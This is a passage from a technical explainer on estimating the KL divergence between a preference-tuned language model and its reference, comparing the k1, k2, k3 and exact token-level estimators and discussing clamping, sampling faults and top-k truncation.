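Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took a fully trained DPO model's greedy responses to held-out prompts. At each of several earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether the next DPO update would make those responses more or less likely. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the updates made them more likely at every checkpoint tested, both for prompts similar to the training data and for prompts from another dataset. If the same is true between those checkpoints, the final responses have a positive mean log-ratio against the model DPO started from.

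Wang and colleagues also separated the push towards preferred responses from the push against rejected ones. On the other dataset's prompts, the push towards preferred responses initially made the final model's responses more likely, while the push against rejected ones made them less likely. Later in training, the two effects reversed. Penalising rejected text can therefore raise the probability of what the model eventually writes, as one would expect if the lost probability moves to responses outside the data.

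### Whether a decoder raises or lowers the estimate

Displacement can contribute to a negative estimate if the decoder avoids the responses that gained probability. Whether it avoids them depends on how many responses shared the gain. In the example, "other" could be a single response that rises from 0.20 to 0.65, or twenty responses that each rise from 0.01 to 0.0325. The KL and the averages on reference samples and on the dataset are the same in both cases.

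| | One other response | Twenty other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before and after tuning (nats) | 1.05 → 0.79 | 1.65 → 2.74 |
| Expected estimate, exact sampling | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Expected estimate, top-2 | 0.716 | −0.544 |
| Expected estimate, greedy | 1.179 | −0.288 |

If tuning raises the probability of only one response, entropy falls and the decoder becomes more likely to return that response. If the gain is spread over twenty responses, entropy rises, and the preferred response is less likely than before tuning but still the most likely of all. Greedy decoding then always returns a response with a negative log-ratio.

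The evidence mostly suggests that DPO makes output less varied. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) compares versions of DPO with different divergence penalties and finds that the usual reverse KL reduces the diversity of generated text. Wang and colleagues' result for greedy responses also suggests that the most likely responses after DPO have gained probability. For such a policy, lower temperatures and truncation tend to raise the estimate. Diversity is only an indirect guide, though, because the estimate depends on whether the tokens the decoder favours gained or lost probability.

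A minimum-length rule also tends to raise the estimate after DPO. The rule forbids the end-of-sequence token until the response reaches the minimum length. That token lost the most probability among the frequent tokens in Liu and colleagues' analysis, so forbidding it removes less probability from the tuned policy than from the reference.

The same change makes responses longer, which lowers a length-normalised figure. Liu and colleagues' best DPO model had a mean output length of 359, compared with 205 before tuning. If the ratio of mean lengths is a reasonable approximation, the added length contributes log(205/359) = −0.56 to the formula for length-normalised log-ratios. The length-normalised figure would be negative only if the divergence term were below 0.56 nats, which could happen in a lightly tuned model but is unlikely after a full DPO run with a small β.

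Reinforcement learning can change entropy in either direction. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained a Llama model with GRPO and a related method, DAPO, without a divergence penalty. With both methods, there was a severe drop in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This suggests that the models were repeating a narrower set of solutions. A reverse KL penalty preserved pass@k on the training task but made the drop worse on other tasks. In contrast, the output distribution of the mathematics model that Wang, Steeves and Liu trained with truncated sampling became flatter. Evaluators therefore need to check a decoder's effect on each model after reinforcement learning, for example by scoring one set of exact samples and one set from the decoder.

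### Published measurements after DPO

Reported KL values after DPO are positive and often large. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports a KL of 174.13 for a Chinese-to-English translation model tuned with standard DPO at β = 0.1, and the next highest KL among its models on that task is 68.12. Under the Gaussian model, even at a KL of 68.12, a single response's log-ratio would have to fall almost six standard deviations below the mean to be negative.

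Some evaluations estimate KL with methods that cannot return a negative value. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) sampled one response to each of 256 prompts from the tuned policy and summed the KL between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also sums a KL at each generation step, for 1,000 instructions. A plain average of log-ratios on the same responses might occasionally have been negative, but these methods would not show it.

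None of these papers reports a negative KL after DPO, so they offer no case that displacement could explain. The forum thread with a KL of −5,530 concerns PPO, and its author gave too few details to identify the cause with confidence. Limited sampling, which Amini and colleagues give as the cause of negative estimates, would not explain a clearly negative average over hundreds of responses from a heavily tuned model. Reusing responses generated before tuning would explain it much better.

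Another possible cause of a negative estimate is a reversed fraction. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* defines the KL as the mean of log [π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses from the tuned policy π. As written, this is the negative of the KL, although the token-level formula that follows has the right sign. Code that implements the printed definition would return a negative value on average for every tuned model, and the average would become more negative as the model drifted further from the reference.

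## Do estimators that cannot go negative solve the problem?

Replacing k1 with an estimator that cannot go negative keeps impossible values out of a training log. When the drift is small, Schulman's k2 and k3 also remove most of the sampling noise. Neither corrects a wrong sampler or wrong scores, and k3 computed on whole responses becomes much noisier than k1 once the drift exceeds about one nat. According to Amos, Kimi k1.5 uses k2 in training and DeepSeekMath uses k3.

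### Half the squared log-ratio

Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a response and r = e^(−ℓ) for the ratio π_ref/π, whose mean over the tuned policy's responses is one, as shown earlier. For small ℓ, e^(−ℓ) is approximately 1 − ℓ + ℓ²/2. Taking the mean of both sides gives 1 ≈ 1 − E[ℓ] + E[ℓ²]/2, and therefore

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ²]/2.

The estimator k2 is the average of ℓ²/2. Every response whose probability has changed adds a positive amount, whichever way it changed.

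The approximation drops the cubic and higher terms, so k2 is biased, and the bias grows with the drift. Under the Gaussian model, the mean of k2 is KL + KL²/2. For Re and colleagues' film-review policy, which has a KL of 6.69 nats, k2 would average about 28. k2 computed on whole responses is therefore not a usable measure of drift for a heavily tuned model.

### Adding a term with mean zero

The estimator k3 starts from k1 and adds a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that fluctuates against the one being estimated. Since r has mean one, r − 1 has mean zero. It is large when ℓ is low and small when ℓ is high, so adding it cancels part of the noise:

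k3 = ℓ + (r − 1), averaged over responses.

No term of k3 can be negative. The inequality log u ≤ u − 1, used to prove that KL is non-negative, gives −ℓ = log r ≤ r − 1, so ℓ + r − 1 ≥ 0 for every response. Equality holds only where the two models assign the same probability. With exact samples, k3 is also unbiased, because E[k3] = KL + E[r] − 1 = KL.

In the three-response example, k3 is 0.046 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.193 for C. The average of these values, weighted by the tuned policy's probabilities, is 0.063, which is the true KL. The standard deviation for a single generation is 0.067 with k3, compared with 0.371 with k1, so k3 needs about one thirtieth as many generations for the same precision.

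The step E[r] = 1, which k3 relies on, holds only if the tuned policy can generate everything the reference can. Amini and colleagues note that this differs from the condition for a finite KL, which is that the reference can generate everything the policy can. If the reference gives a total probability c to the responses that the policy can generate, k3 averages KL − (1 − c). Ordinary language models meet k3's condition because a softmax gives every token some probability, but truncated decoders do not. The top-2 decoder in the earlier example has a KL of 0.129 from the reference, and it never produces C, to which the reference gives 0.10. Even with the decoder's own probabilities in the formula, k3 would average only 0.029, while k1 would correctly average 0.129.

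Rounding can also break the guarantee. Yang and colleagues analyse r − 1 − log r, the formula for k3, and find that in FP32 its relative error exceeds 100% once r is within about 0.00035 of one, so the computed value can be zero or negative. The same error formula gives a threshold of about 0.09 for BF16, which means k3 in BF16 is mostly rounding noise for any token whose probability has changed by less than 9%.

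### Schulman's numbers

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with unit variance, using ten million samples. The means differed by 0.1 in one test and by 1 in the other, so the true KLs were 0.005 and 0.5. The standard deviations below are for a single sample, divided by the true KL.

| True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 | Bias of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
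| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |

k1 and k3 have no bias in either test. For a standard error of 10%, k3 cuts the 40,000 responses that k1 needs at a KL of 0.005 to about 200, but the 400 needed at 0.5 only to about 290. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2, which is right for these two cases, but neither test covers a drift of several nats.

### Why the advantage reverses

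Under the Gaussian model, the variance of a single log-ratio is 2·KL, and the variance of a single k3 term is

e^(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL.

This formula reproduces Schulman's figures for k3. The variance of k3 exceeds that of k1, which is 2·KL, once the drift passes about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, the standard deviation is 7.0 for k3 and 2.0 for k1. At 6.76 nats, it is about 860 for k3 and 3.7 for k1.

The k3 estimate can be far off because the ratio r has no upper limit. Suppose that tuning cuts the probability of one response from 0.2 to 0.0001. Its log-ratio is −7.6, which is unremarkable in a k1 average, but r is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000, so its k3 term is about 1,991. In a sample of 1,000 generations, this response is absent about 90% of the time, which makes the k3 estimate 0.2 nats too low. When the response does appear, usually once, the estimate is about 1.8 nats too high. The errors average out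 over many repetitions, but most people run the measurement once and usually get the low value.

Averaging r over samples from π is importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier for decoders. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the method needs roughly e^L samples, where L is the KL of the target distribution from the sampling distribution, which here is the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). With far fewer samples, the average of r is probably below one. A forward KL of 10 nats requires about 22,000 responses to a single prompt, and 20 nats requires nearly 500 million. The exact number also depends on how widely the log-ratios vary. A finite KL also doesn't guarantee a finite variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example of importance sampling with finite KL but infinite mean squared error.

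### The test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on their film-review model. The reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. For DPO, they used 5,000 examples, sampling four responses per prompt and forming six pairs from them. A sentiment classifier labeled the more positive response in each pair as preferred. For the evaluation, they sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 openings from other reviews.

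They then computed each estimator with one, five or ten responses per prompt and repeated this until they had used all 4,000. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the results in nats.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |

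k3 would need about 250 times as many responses to match the precision of k1. Its estimates varied most for neutral and negative openings. After those openings, the tuned model occasionally still wrote a negative review, to which the reference model gave a far higher probability than the tuned model did.

The last row multiplies r − 1 by a coefficient λ instead of one, which leaves the estimator unbiased. The variance is smallest at

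λ = [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)] / Var(r).

Amini and colleagues estimated the best coefficient from 1,000 samples. Under the Gaussian model, the formula gives 0.995 at a KL of 0.005, 0.58 at 0.5 and about 0.00002 at 6.76. Each value is also the share of k1's variance that the best coefficient removes. At the film-review model's drift, the best coefficient is therefore nearly zero and the control variate barely changes k1, which explains why the first and last rows agree. A coefficient other than one also removes the guarantee that no term is negative. For example, with λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the term is −0.08.

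k3 is unbiased in theory, yet it came out 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues blame numerical instability in computing r − 1. Missing responses are a simpler explanation. On any set of responses, k3 minus k1 equals the average of r minus one, so the average ratio in this experiment was 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, where theory requires one. The roughly two million responses seem to have missed the rare ones that carry the other half. Overflow, the obvious numerical fault with large ratios, would have made the estimate infinite instead of too low.

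The repetitions do not reveal this. Dividing 2.54 by the square root of 4,000 gives a standard error of 0.04, which makes 6.28 look precise. But the standard error is computed from the same responses, and the missing responses affect it even more than they affect the mean. The Gaussian model predicts a standard deviation of about 38, not 2.54. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the observed variance to judge whether importance sampling has converged. The identical means in the three columns do not confirm the estimate either, since they come from the same 4,000 responses in groups of different sizes.

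### Per response or per token

Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses. Training code usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, as in the definition that Shah and colleagues give:

k3 per token = Σ_t (ℓ_t + r_t − 1),

where ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the token at position t and r_t = e^(−ℓ_t). The two versions give different numbers for the same text. In the earlier two-token response, the ratios π_ref/π are 1.2 and 0.667. The token terms are 0.018 and 0.072, which add up to 0.090. The ratio for the whole response is 0.8, and k3 per response is 0.223 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.023.

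Both versions are non-negative, and with exact samples both estimate the KL per response without bias. In each context, r_t has a mean of 1 when the next token is sampled from π, so the added terms again have mean zero.

The per-token version avoids the enormous values of r that come from multiplying the ratios of all tokens together. If a KL of 6.76 nats is spread evenly over 100 independent tokens, each following the Gaussian model, the standard deviation for one response is about 1.0 with k3 per token, 3.7 with k1 and 860 with k3 per response. The film-review experiment did not include the per-token version, so its result is not evidence against that version.

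Real drift is less even, so a single token can still have a huge ratio. If tuning cuts the probability of opening with "Unfortunately" from 0.5 to 0.001, r_t is 500 for that token, which now opens about one in 1,000 responses. The per-token version keeps k3 useful over a wider range, but how much wider depends on how concentrated the drift is. A report that gives a k3 value should state which version the code computes.

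### A sampling fault that no longer shows

The proof that k3 is non-negative holds for any text, including text from the wrong distribution. In the three-response example with top-2 sampling, k1 has an expected value of −0.094, so after enough samples its negative average reveals the fault. k3 has an expected value of +0.031, which is about half the true KL of 0.063 but still plausible for a KL divergence.

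The next table gives the value that each estimator approaches as the number of samples grows. In the last column, the responses come from the reference model, as when someone reuses responses generated before tuning.

| Estimator | Exact samples | Top-2 sampling | Reference's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.063 | −0.094 | −0.057 |
| k2 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| k3 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
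| k1, average clamped at zero | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| k1, absolute value of average | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.057 |

The error can also make the drift look larger. In the likelihood displacement example, the true KL is 0.576, but k3 on the reference's responses averages 2.08. Unmasked padding can produce a larger overestimate. The 40 padding positions that earlier contributed −80 nats to k1 contribute about +176 in total when k3 is computed token by token, because each log-ratio of −2 becomes −2 + 7.39 − 1 = 4.39.

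k3 does help with one danger of negative estimates, the bonus they pay during training. In the earlier case of a policy that shifts probability to a token its top-2 sampler discards, k1 came to −7.6 nats over 53 tokens. k3 per token gives +0.57, so the policy pays a small penalty instead of collecting a bonus. The true KL in that case is 3.3 nats, however, and the penalty is less than a fifth of what it should be.

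Logging k1 alongside k3 restores the warning and needs no extra log-probabilities. The k3 estimate minus the k1 estimate is the average of r − 1, which should be near zero when the samples are exact and the drift is small. With top-2 sampling, the average ratio in the example is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. Its standard error over 1,000 exact samples would be about 0.01, so chance is very unlikely to explain an excess of 0.125. The check is not useful when drift is large, because the average ratio can then be 0.52 even if the sampling is correct.

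### Clamping and absolute values

Some implementations compute k1 and then remove negative values, either by clamping them to zero or by taking the absolute value. Both raise the expected estimate. Because |x| = 2·max(0, x) − x, taking the absolute value raises it by exactly twice as much as clamping.

How much they add depends on whether the code changes each response's log-ratio or only the final average. The expected results below assume the Gaussian model, a KL of 0.005 and 100 responses.

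| Repair | Applied to the average | Applied to each response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Clamp at zero | 0.0070 | 0.042 |
| Absolute value | 0.0090 | 0.080 |

Clamping the average at zero overstates the KL divergence by 40%, but this bias disappears as the number of responses grows. Clamping each response's log-ratio overstates it more than eightfold, even with more responses, because no negative log-ratios remain to offset the positive ones. Averaging clamped estimates over many small batches does not remove the bias of the small batches.

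When faulty sampling makes the estimate negative, clamping it to zero is worse than displaying k3, because a value of zero indicates no drift at all. Yang and colleagues object that clamping rounding errors "hides the symptom and leaves the error," and the same objection applies here.

### The reference point in KTO

One preference-tuning method has a clamped estimate built into its loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses with the label "desirable" or "undesirable", so the method needs no preference pairs. The value of a desirable response is

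λ_D · σ(β · (ℓ − z_0)),

where λ_D is a weight and the reference point z_0 stands for KL(π‖π_ref). For an undesirable response, the difference is z_0 − ℓ and the weight is λ_U. Training raises these values. With β = 0.1 and a weight of one, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 5 has a value of 0.62 if z_0 is zero, but only 0.50 if z_0 is also 5. The reference point therefore removes the credit for a rise in log-ratio that merely matches the policy's overall drift.

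Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using each prompt's own response because people often chose these responses as especially good or bad examples, so their log-ratios are unusually large.

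Ethayarajh and colleagues call the clamped estimate a biased surrogate for the KL. Clamping biases it upwards, while the mismatched responses can bias it in either direction. If ν is the distribution of those responses, the average before clamping approaches KL(ν‖π_ref) − KL(ν‖π), by the same identity as for decoders. This difference is negative whenever tuning has made the stored responses less likely after the wrong prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this to happen with undesirable responses, which the policy may learn to avoid whatever the prompt, and warn that the reference point may then be too low. They also expect the reference point to approach zero quickly if supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses came first, and suggest setting it to zero in that case.

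A poor estimate of the KL can still be useful in a loss. KTO does not differentiate through the reference point, which only determines where the value function levels off. Removing the reference point when tuning a model on UltraFeedback lowered its score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 53.5 to 49.5 and on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 49.0, with almost no change on two other benchmarks. But the reference point should not be reported as the model's drift, because it can be zero even when the KL is large. Measuring the drift of a KTO model still requires fresh responses from the model.

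### Value and gradient

An accurate estimate of the KL need not give the right gradient for reducing it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses how changing the policy changes which responses are generated. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 gives zero on average, while differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. k2 gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL even though its value is biased. This holds when the code treats a response as a single unit, but summing token-level losses leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

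## Does computing the divergence exactly at each token give a better estimate?

k1, k2 and k3 use only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy happened to generate. The exact token-level estimator uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, so chance affects it only through the contexts that the policy reaches. It is unbiased and cannot go negative. It is usually also more precise than k1, slightly so for some heavily tuned models and much more so for nearly identical ones. There are exceptions, although the paper that introduced the estimator under this name claimed to prove that there could be none.

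### Averaging over the next token

The estimator replaces ℓ_t, the log-ratio of the sampled token at position t, with its mean in that context, which is the KL between the two next-token distributions:

K_t = Σ_v π(v|h_t) · log [π(v|h_t)/π_ref(v|h_t)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the end token. It then adds up the K_t of each response and averages over the M responses:

K̂ = (1/M) · Σ_m Σ_t K_t.

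The sum includes the position where the response ended. By the chain rule, the mean of Σ_t K_t over the policy's own responses is KL(π‖π_ref), so the estimator is unbiased. By Gibbs' inequality, each K_t is nonnegative, and so is their sum, apart from rounding errors. Amini and colleagues call this the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after the statistical technique of replacing a random quantity with its average given partial information.

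In the earlier example with the three responses A, B and C, each response is a single token and the only context is the prompt, so the exact calculation gives the true KL, 0.063, for every generation. k1 gave −0.057 for an ordinary sample of ten. With longer responses, some noise remains in the exact calculation because the tokens in different responses follow different contexts.

Computing K_t exactly adds little to the running time. At each position, the output layer already needs about d multiplications for every token in the vocabulary, where d is the number of components in the model's internal vectors and is in the hundreds or thousands. Amini and colleagues point out that K_t adds only a few operations per vocabulary token.

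Memory is more of a problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts the vocabularies of modern models at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Storing a 32-bit number for every vocabulary token at each position of a 1,000-token response takes 0.5 to 1 gigabyte per model, while k1 needs 4 kilobytes. Someone who only wants to measure drift can avoid this by processing a few positions at a time and keeping only the running sum. But training code needs the values again to compute gradients, and a reference model on a separate server would have to send its whole distribution over the network. The estimator can't be used with a model whose interface returns only text.

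### The film-review test

Amini and colleagues included the token-level estimator in their comparison on the GPT-2 film-review model. With one response to each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and the token-level estimator gave 6.76 ± 0.11. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the token-level estimator needs about half as many responses for the same precision. k3, computed on whole responses, was much noisier than either.

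In the repetition by Re and colleagues, computing the divergence exactly at each token reduced the standard deviation for a single response from 3.32 to 2.05 nats. The estimator reduces only the noise among responses to the same prompt. If the true KL has a standard deviation of 2 nats across prompts, as assumed earlier for illustration, the standard error with 512 prompts and one response each falls from 0.17 to 0.13 nats.

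Amini and colleagues also applied the token-level approach to the gradient of the KL penalty during training. They trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews with a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Over five runs with each estimator, reward and KL varied widely with the plain gradient, while the token-level gradient consistently gave high reward with moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 and compared them using the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both reward and KL. Models trained with the token-level gradient made up 76% of the frontier, and 95% of the part with a KL below 5 nats. If the estimator made no difference, one would expect about 50%. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one small model and one task.

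### The variance guarantee, and why it fails

The paper also contains a theorem that the token-level estimator never has higher variance than k1. The abstract of the conference version, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, repeats the claim with the word "provably". In October 2026, Re and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, showed that the theorem is false. The estimator is still unbiased and non-negative.

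A small example shows the problem. The tuned policy starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A it always generates C and stops, and after B it stops immediately. The reference starts with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A it generates C with probability 2/3, and after B it also stops immediately.

| Response | Probability under π | Token log-ratios | Plain estimator | Token-level estimator |
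|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.5 | −0.182, then 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.426 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.020 |

The true KL is 0.223, and the plain estimator returns it every time. For the response A, C, the negative first term cancels part of the positive second one. The token-level estimator replaces the first term with its average over A and B, which is 0.020, but the second term stays at 0.405 because C is certain once A has appeared. This removes the cancellation, so the estimate is either far too high or far too low. Its average is still 0.223, but its standard deviation is 0.203 instead of zero. Re and colleagues give a similar example, in which the plain estimator always returns 0.693 and the token-level one returns 0.144 or 1.242.

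In general, let ℓ be the log-ratio of a response, K its token-level value Σ_t K_t, and N = ℓ − K the noise that the averaging removes. Then

Var(ℓ) = Var(K) + Var(N) + 2·Cov(K, N).

Removing N lowers the variance unless Cov(K, N) is below −Var(N)/2. This rearranges the condition that Re and colleagues prove. In the example, N is −0.203 for the response that starts with A, and K is 0.203 above its mean. For the response that starts with B, N is +0.203 and K is 0.203 below its mean, so N exactly cancels the variation in K. A similar pattern could arise in a real model if tuning made an opening slightly rarer but also made the model always continue it the same way.

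The Rao–Blackwell argument holds for each token term separately, since the variance of K_t is never higher than that of ℓ_t. But the variance of a sum also depends on the covariances between its terms, which averaging changes. The proof by Amini and colleagues gives each position its own independent copy of the response, then replaces all the copies with a single response. This replacement is valid for means but not for variances, because the tokens of a single response have covariances that independent copies lack. Their proof for the gradient uses the same step, so it does not establish a guarantee either.

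The counterexample depends on the policy being almost certain of C. If π instead picks another token after A 1% of the time, that token has a log-ratio of about −3.5. The plain estimator's standard deviation then rises to 0.28 and the token-level estimator's falls to 0.18, so the token-level estimator is again more precise. At 0.1%, the plain estimator is still more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.14 against 0.20. Real models seldom have so little randomness over a whole response, which may explain why exceptions are uncommon in practice.

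### Measured variance

Re and colleagues compared the two estimators on several pairs of models. They sampled responses of up to 256 tokens at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary in FP32. Each comparison used 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses per prompt for GPT-2 and 100 for the larger models. Tülu-3 is an eight-billion-parameter chat model tuned with DPO, and its reference is the model before DPO. Gemma-2 has nine billion parameters and went through three rounds of SPPO (self-play preference optimization), each starting from the model the previous round produced.

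| Tuned policy and reference | Variance relative to k1 | Equivalent increase in responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| Tülu-3 | 0.77 | 1.3 times |
| Gemma-2 after SPPO, against the original | 0.32 | 3.1 times |
| Gemma-2, consecutive SPPO rounds | 0.06 to 0.11 | 9 to 17 times |

The benefit is largest when the two models are close, which is also when k1 is most likely to be negative. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, the variance of ℓ is 2·KL. The standard deviation of K is typically some fraction c of the KL, so its variance is c²·KL². The variance of K divided by that of ℓ is therefore c²·KL/2, which shrinks as the KL does. Ignoring differences between prompts, averaging K takes about 100·c² responses to reach a standard error of 10%, however small the KL is. In the repeated film-review experiment, c was 2.05/6.69, or 0.31. If c were the same at a KL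 of 0.005 nats, ten responses would be enough, compared with about 200 for k3 and 40,000 for k1. Ten is only a rough guide, because nobody has reported c for such small drifts.

The 0.86 for GPT-2 is much higher than the variance ratio of 0.38 implied by the standard deviations of 3.32 and 2.05 in the repeated experiment. The policy is the same, but the repeated experiment apparently used responses of at most 50 tokens, as Amini and colleagues had done. Length plausibly matters because the tone of a review persists. If a review enters a region where the models disagree strongly and stays there, the differences in K between responses grow in proportion to length, and their variance grows with the square of length. The noise that averaging removes grows more slowly, so the ratio would rise with length.

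k1 had the lower variance in 63 of the 4,096 cases (1.5%). All 63 came from Tülu-3, where they made up 12.3% of the prompts. Their median variance ratio was 1.134. With 100 responses per prompt, the ratio for a single prompt can easily be off by 10% through chance, so some of the 63 may not be true exceptions. Even if all of them are, the loss is small, and the exact per-token estimator was still better for Tülu-3 as a whole.

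Re and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for gradients, at 20 checkpoints of a DPO run with GPT-2. For the KL gradient, the token-level version had 35% of the plain version's variance at step 50 and 92% at step 938, the end of training. The token-level version was never worse in these tests, despite the gap in the proof. Its benefit shrank as the policy moved away from the reference, as it did for the value of the KL.

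### A fitted coefficient

A mixture of the two estimators avoids most of the remaining losses:

K̂_α = k1 − α · (k1 − K̂).

With α = 0 this is the plain estimator, and with α = 1 it is the token-level one. Both have the same mean, so the mixture is unbiased for any fixed α. The variance is smallest at

α = Cov(k1, k1 − K̂) / Var(k1 − K̂),

and at this value it cannot exceed that of k1. In the example with A and B, k1 never varies, so the covariance is zero and the formula correctly chooses α = 0.

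In practice, the coefficient must be estimated from data. Fitting it on the same responses used to estimate the divergence can bias that estimate, so Re and colleagues use cross-fitting, which divides the responses into groups and fits the coefficient for each group on the others. On the 63 prompts where the token-level estimator did worse than k1, this lowered the median variance ratio from 1.134 to 0.974 and brought 65.1% of the ratios below one. In the repeated film-review experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90.

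Unless α is exactly one, the mixture still includes part of k1 and can be negative, which is a drawback for anyone who chose the token-level estimator to avoid negative values. For most measurements, the small gain in precision does not justify fitting and explaining a second quantity.

### Predicting the rest of the response

The token-level estimator ignored what would follow A, which is why it went wrong in the example. Re and colleagues derive a broader family of estimators that can take the continuation into account. Each uses a potential, a function φ that assigns a number to every partial response. A finished response is assigned its log-ratio, which therefore equals the potential of the empty response plus the change in potential at each token. The estimator replaces each change with its average over the next token. Any potential gives an unbiased estimate, provided the sums converge.

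If φ is the log-ratio of the tokens so far, its average change at each position is K_t, which gives the exact token-level estimator. The ideal potential is the expected log-ratio of the finished response, given the tokens so far. This is −0.182 + 0.405 = 0.223 after A and also 0.223 after B, so the estimator returns 0.223 every time, as k1 does.

Computing the ideal potential for a real model would require knowing the expected drift over the rest of every response, which is as hard as the original problem. A separate model could learn to predict this drift. Re and colleagues trained predictors for another task, estimating how often a small story-writing model produces text of a given reading level, and reduced the variance of an existing method by about 12%. For KL they have tested only the log-ratio, so it is not yet known how much a learned potential would improve a drift measurement.

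### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Most of the probability at a typical position belongs to a few tokens, so a faster method computes the KL sum over only the k most probable ones. Whether the result is still a valid estimate depends on how the method handles the remaining tokens, called the tail.

For example, at a position with four possible tokens, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the tuned policy gives them 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The KL is 0.089. With k = 2, the methods in use give these results.

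| Treatment of the tail | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop it | −0.076 |
| Drop it and rescale both distributions | 0.023 |
| Merge it into a single token | 0.063 |
| Sample one tail token | 0.144 or −0.076, with mean 0.089 |

Dropping the tail gives a negative number even without sampling noise, because the two remaining terms are only part of the KL sum. When tuning moves probability out of the top k tokens, the terms for those tokens tend to be negative and the positive terms are in the tail.

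The error is most serious when the drift is small. Suppose the top k tokens have a total probability of 0.990 under the reference and 0.989 under the tuned policy, with no other change. The KL is 0.00005 nats per token, but the truncated sum is −0.001. Over 1,000 tokens, the true value is 0.05 nats and the truncated estimate is −1. The estimate is negative because all of the positive terms in the sum come from the omitted tokens, even though their total probability is only about 1%.

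Rescaling both distributions makes the result non-negative but ignores any probability that moved between the top k and the tail. *ResOPD* (2026), a paper on training a student model to match a teacher, notes that people often conflate rescaling with truncation, and that neither generally gives the right gradient. Merging the tail into one token keeps the shift in probability between the top k and the tail, and loses only changes within the tail. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* shows that the resulting estimate falls short by exactly the tail's probability times the KL between the two distributions inside the tail, which in the example is 0.20 · 0.131 = 0.026. The merged estimate can be too low but never negative, and it needs only the probabilities of the top k tokens.

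Zhang and Ba avoid the bias by sampling from the tail. They compute the sum exactly over the top k tokens, draw one tail token in proportion to its probability under π, and add its log-ratio multiplied by the tail's total probability. The estimate's mean equals the full KL for any k, and memory use grows with k instead of with the vocabulary. The full sum is never negative, but a single draw can make this estimate negative at one position, as the last row of the table shows. The token that the policy generated can replace the extra draw if it falls in the tail, but it usually doesn't, which makes the estimate noisier.

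Whether the tail matters in training is less clear. Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a forward KL penalty and k = 32. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 42.3% with the sampled tail and 42.2% without it. In a synthetic test, leaving out the tail gave a smaller gradient error until the number of samples passed a critical point, because the sampled tail adds noise. They recommend including the tail when k is small and say that truncation may be enough when k is large.

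*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for lenses, small trained modules that turn a model's internal states into next-token predictions. Training on only the top k tokens gave a lower KL at the last layer, where predictions are already close to the model's output, while adding a sample of the remaining tokens gave a lower KL at early layers and on average.

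Averaging a drift measurement over many thousands of tokens removes most of the noise from sampling the tail, but not the bias from dropping it. Measurements should therefore include the sampled tail, or merge the tail tokens into a single category if a slight underestimate is acceptable.

### Contexts from the wrong distribution

The exact sum at each position removes the choice of the next token from the estimate, but the contexts still come from whatever distribution μ generated the responses. With enough samples, the estimator approaches

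E[ Σ_t K_t ], with responses drawn from μ.

This can never be negative, and it equals KL(π‖π_ref) only if μ leads to the same average as π does.

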